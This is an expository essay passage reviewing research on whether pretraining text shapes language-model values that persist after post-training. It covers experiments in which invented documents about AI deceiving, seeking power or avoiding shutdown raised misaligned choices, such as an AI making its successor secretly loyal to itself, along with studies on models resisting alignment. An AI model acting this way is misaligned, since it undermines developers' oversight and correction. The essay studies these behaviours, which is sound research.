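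| Return | A response that had disappeared in ordinary use comes back under unusual prompts or after further training |
| Support | Removing the early disposition weakens the later one |

Researchers can look for selection, residue and return without assuming that the model feels anything, because all three concern the model's behavior after different training or in different settings. Some human fears return simply because time has passed, but time alone doesn't change a model whose weights stay the same. A "threat" to a model is also only more text, unless something in the model can be frightened.

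Researchers could test for support by removing a need or by satisfying it, but only the first test applies to AI. Engineers can try to remove an early disposition by leaving out the text that produced it or by altering the network directly. They can't satisfy it, because a tendency to produce certain words is not a need. In Marta's case, a good marriage might satisfy her need for dependable people, but there is no practical way to go back and remove that need.

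"Visceral" is only an analogy when people apply it to a model. The word implies something felt and wordless, but a model's early dispositions come from words, and whether models feel anything is an open question. A model may write that it is afraid of being switched off because people have often written about being afraid to die, so the sentence alone is not evidence that it feels fear. At most, a model's "visceral" layer could be one that formed early, works automatically and is hard for the model to report.

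## What experiments show about early and late training in language models

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models with different pretraining often still behaved differently after identical post-training, though in other experiments a modest amount of later training changed models a great deal. Pretraining is usually far larger than post-training, so it is hard to tell whether its influence comes from its timing or its size.

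### Different pretraining, identical post-training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. The researchers built four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most documents about AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary web text plus millions of invented news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in the third model's invented documents chose to deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down, while those in the fourth model's chose to behave well in similar situations.

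The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions, each with two possible answers. In the misaligned answer, the AI would pursue its own power or survival against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

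| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When also prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

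A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect confusion more than bad intentions. The study is stronger evidence that good examples teach good answers than that gloomy writing about AI makes models dangerous. The models may also have learned only a narrow lesson, since the documents barely affected their scores on the five standard personality traits, and a different set of texts, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give Huck a loyal AI companion, worked much less well.

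Post-training also did little to challenge what the models had learned, and a disposition is more likely to last if later training doesn't contradict it. Tice and colleagues point out that its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, not AI systems that seek power.

The third model is harder to explain. After post-training, it chose misaligned answers less often than the ordinary model, although it should have ended up the worst behaved if early dispositions simply persisted. A model trained on many examples of bad behavior may represent it more distinctly, which would give later training a clearer target. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences could also be due to chance.

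### Concern for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to instil compassion for animals, a value that developers usually neglect. They trained one copy of a Llama model on about 2,500 invented reports saying, for example, that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. Another AI model scored their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

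| Unrelated examples seen afterwards | Trained on reports | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The reports' large advantage was gone after 5,000 unrelated examples, but about a third of the gap closed because the second copy improved. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this copy learned a better way of answering from the unrelated examples, so the final scores don't show that either copy had lost all its concern for animals.

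Models trained on reports about animals also showed more compassion for people than models trained on reports about dense cities did. This side effect lasted better than the main effect and remained after unrelated training.

The result for animals seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, but the order of training was different. "Midtraining" usually means a stage between pretraining and post-training, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran this comparison on a model that had already completed post-training. The concern for animals was therefore recent and shallow, and further training then disrupted it. The two copies were also trained on different amounts of relevant text, 5.12 million tokens of reports and 0.19 million tokens of answers, so the initial advantage may have come from the larger amount.

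### When opinions change during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training. Another model judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the models' answers came early in the first stage of post-training, when the models learned by imitating examples.

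The effect depended heavily on the choice of examples. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and its share of neutral answers came close to its peak within the first 9% of that stage. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more likely to answer neutrally. The makers of both collections mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

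The next stage, preference training, makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. With two standard datasets, it usually changed the models' stances only a little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in style. One method, however, raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs that clearly disagreed, DPO, a common method, made a model that already leaned towards supporting immigration 53 points more supportive. Training it to oppose immigration moved it only part of the way towards opposition.

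In the formula for training by reward, a reward multiplies an answer's earlier odds, which helps explain this. If it multiplies them by nine, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 90%, but one that starts at 10% rises only to 50%. A model's earlier opinion can therefore seem hard to train away merely because the new one started at a low probability, and a stronger reward would overcome that.

*Value Drifts* did not study pretraining, so its "early" opinions come from the first part of post-training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggests that the same stage matters in a much larger system. The team took a version of Gemini that had only been through pretraining and trained it on examples. Most of the safety-related properties they examined seemed to come from pretraining and this training on examples together, not from later reinforcement learning, which is training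 by reward. The team warns that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

Studies of traits other than values have mixed results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data of different pretrained models and traced their errors of judgement mainly to pretraining rather than to the instructions. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, found that early patterns can also change after later training. They pretrained models on nine mixtures of text and checked whether the mixtures that produced the most confident models still did so after training on examples. The average correlation between confidence before and after this training was .66 for models with 240 million parameters but .41 for models with a billion, and some correlations between individual tests were negative at the larger size.

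A negative correlation means that the text that went with more confidence at first went with less confidence later. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be statistically significant, so a few negative ones could easily be due to chance. The correlations also concern confidence, not values. For accuracy, the average correlation instead rose with model size, from .49 to .59, so Fan's results do not show that larger models generally forget their pretraining.

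### A value "locked in" by pretraining

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked four ways of changing a model's values from shallowest to deepest: changing the prompt, having the model reason in writing before it answers, post-training, and more pretraining. They measured how far the first three moved each of Schwartz's ten values in two models. A prompt was enough to change the value in at least 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value. They described only one combination, tradition in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, as locked in by pretraining.

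Zhang and colleagues counted a value as locked in if none of the first three methods moved it far enough. They did not show that more pretraining would have moved it, which weakens the comparison with former evangelicals, who also seem to hold on to tradition. Their threshold also seems to have varied. Training on examples moved tradition by 0.227, which they judged too little, yet in a later check on other data they counted a shift of 0.215 in the same model's conformity as enough. They did not report the effect of training on examples in that check, although it was the method that had moved tradition furthest. In the other model, a Llama, training on examples moved tradition by 0.551.

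The ranking also did poorly at predicting which method would be needed on the new data. It was right for 14 of the 20 combinations, while always guessing that a prompt would be enough would have been right for 17. So most of the values in these two models were easy to change, and the evidence that any of them was locked in is weak.

### How training one value changes others

Training a model to hold one value can change others that nobody meant to change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four pretrained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66. They used scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If training raised the share of choices that favoured some value from $a$ to $a'$, they scored the effect as

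$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a}$$

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the model achieved. A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, scores 0.5. (When the share falls, they divide the change by $a$ instead.)

The researchers then tried to predict these effects beforehand. Comparing written descriptions of the values barely worked, with a correlation of .05. Methods that compared the network's internal activity as it processed answers supporting or opposing each value did much better, with the best reaching about .45. Even a perfect measure of similarity could have reached only about .89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas teaching value A may strengthen value B more than teaching B strengthens A.

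This suggests a mechanism for the layered picture, in which earlier learning could steer what a model takes from later training. Two values may sound unrelated but be close together in the network, so training one also shifts the other. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

The pattern of similarities was much the same in all four models, with an average correlation of .84 across models and training methods. This fits Beren Millidge's expectation that models trained on human writing will form similar concepts of human values. But Liu and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so they could not show which texts produced the pattern or whether different texts would have changed it.

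### Models that disavow bias

Tests of social bias provide the closest parallel in AI to the gap between people's stated and implicit attitudes. Psychologists often measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort faces and words as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "Black" and "unpleasant" share a key than when "Black" and "pleasant" do is thought to associate "Black" with "unpleasant". *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, adapted this test for language models. The model chooses which of two names, such as John and Sara, goes with words such as "professional" and "kitchen".

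Bai's team published the final version in 2025. *Could you be wrong* (2025) summarises the finding that most of the models passed direct tests of bias but still made racist, sexist and other stereotyped pairings. It also reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own choices when prompted to reconsider. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tests for this kind of conflict by measuring a model's associations and then asking the model to judge them.

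Models probably learn the associations from pretraining text and learn to disavow prejudice in post-training. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which much simpler programs that learn only which words occur together picked up associations like those people show on the test, so ordinary text is enough to produce them. Letting a model reason before it answers reduces the bias only selectively, according to the paper's title. This resembles the theory of dual attitudes, in which the newer attitude takes effort to retrieve.

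The parallel is limited, in part because researchers have long disputed what the human test measures. A model asked to match "kitchen" with John or Sara may also treat this as a request for the usual stereotype, much as a person could complete the stereotype without believing it. And post-training may never have included a task like this one. In that case, the model's answer would not show that an old association remained after training against it.

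### Earlier or larger?

Pretraining comes first, but it also usually involves far more text than post-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that size is what matters. Its central result concerns a model that has learned from two sets of data and then receives some further training. How well the model still fits each set changes in inverse proportion to the set's size:

$$\frac{\text{relative change for the small set}}{\text{relative change for the large set}} \approx \frac{\text{size of the large set}}{\text{size of the small set}}$$

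The models in *Alignment Pretraining* saw about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about four billion during its first stage. By this formula, further training would disturb what they learned in that stage almost 140 times as fast as what they learned before it. The formula does not depend on the order of the two sets, so if it is right, a model trained on the small set first and the much larger one second would tend to revert to what it learned from the larger set.

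It may be better, however, to compare only the text about how an AI should behave, since most of the training text is about other things. The well-behaved model read about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents. Only 7% of its post-training conversations concerned safety, or roughly 0.3 billion tokens if those conversations were of average length. By that estimate, there was still about 20 times as much relevant early text as relevant late text.

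In further experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding a much smaller amount of the text late in training worked nearly as well as including it throughout. Some models were trained on only about 500 million tokens of the documents, either during roughly the last 9% of pretraining or in a short extra stage at the very end. After post-training, the model trained on documents throughout chose misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on a tenth as many at the very end. These figures are not directly comparable with the 9% misalignment rate given earlier, which depended on a particular prompt.

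Before post-training, adding the documents late had worked slightly better than including them throughout. Among models trained on data with other text about AI removed, the rate of misaligned answers was 4.2% with documents throughout, 2.3% with documents only in the last 9%, and 2.8% with documents only at the very end. The last two conditions used the same amount of invented text, so comparing them is close to a test of timing alone. The difference was small, but both stages were late, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a model reads the same text at the beginning.

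In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 600 billion tokens. They began adding safety material, such as harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, at the start, after 20% or after 60% of pretraining. Adding it from the start was not always best, even though those models saw safety material earliest and saw the most of it. In ordinary use, starting after 20% or 60% generally produced safer models. After the models had some unrelated training in mathematics, those that started at 0% or 20% did best. Starting at 0% was also best when the researchers added a search method that drops answers likely to become harmful.

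An earlier start also meant more safety material, because the material continued to the end once introduced. The advantage of early starts after the mathematics training could therefore come from the timing or the amount. Early starts did worse in ordinary use, which is more informative because neither explanation would lead us to expect it.

The order of training itself leaves a trace in a model. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers trained a model on six sets of data in sequence, then on all six mixed together for 30 more rounds. Before the mixed training, a simple classifier using the network's internal activity could distinguish items in the first set from items in the last with 80% to 90% accuracy. After it, accuracy was still about 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Detecting this trace doesn't show that it affects the model's behavior.

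To separate the effects of order and volume, researchers would need to train models on two conflicting values and vary both the order and the amount of training on each. For example, some documents could describe assistants who put honesty before loyalty to their employer, and others could describe assistants who do the reverse. The table shows which value models would favor under each of three hypotheses.

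| First | Second | If the earlier text wins | If the larger text wins | If the later text wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, 5 billion tokens | Loyalty, 0.5 billion | Honesty | Honesty | Loyalty |
| Honesty, 0.5 billion | Loyalty, 5 billion | Honesty | Loyalty | Loyalty |
| Honesty, 2.5 billion | Loyalty, 2.5 billion | Honesty | Neither | Loyalty |

The first two hypotheses make the same prediction for the first row, which resembles ordinary training, but different predictions for the second. The researchers would also train models with the two values swapped, in case one is easier to learn. They would have to use the same kind of document throughout and keep the size of each adjustment to the network constant, because developers usually make smaller adjustments as training goes on. Finally, they would give every model the same unrelated training and test which value persisted best.

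None of the experiments described here does all of this. The partial tests give little evidence that a value becomes more firmly established in a model just because it was trained first.

### Support, selection, residue and return

Selection has the best evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models given the same post-training behaved differently depending on the text they had been trained on earlier. Tice and colleagues accidentally came close to a strict test of selection, because their post-training examples included so little about AI seeking power that the models had to rely on something else. *Value Drifts* reports that preference training moves a model more easily towards a stance it already tends to express, although that stance may have come from earlier in post-training.

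The stereotyped pairings are the clearest candidates for residue. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes another possible case. Models often show an unwanted trait, such as expressing negative emotion or getting the date wrong, even when developers remove examples of it from the post-training data. The team considers seven explanations. The trait may be left over from pretraining, but it could also come from examples that encourage it without openly displaying it.

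Further training could plausibly return a model to its earlier values, but this is less certain. *Language Models Resist Alignment* predicts that further training will tend to push a model back towards its pretraining, somewhat as an extinguished fear comes back in a new setting. In the animal study, unrelated training eroded a recently added concern. To establish a return, researchers would also have to show that the model went back to its old answers. The comparison between reports and questions can't show this because it did not include the original model's score.

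There is hardly any evidence for support. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on text about misbehaving AI seems to have made later training against misbehavior more effective for the third model, which may be an example of something like support. Sam and colleagues similarly found that models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe before post-training, though those models had also seen no examples of refusing a harmful request. In both cases, learning what bad behavior looks like seems to help, and a model can learn this without being disposed to behave badly.
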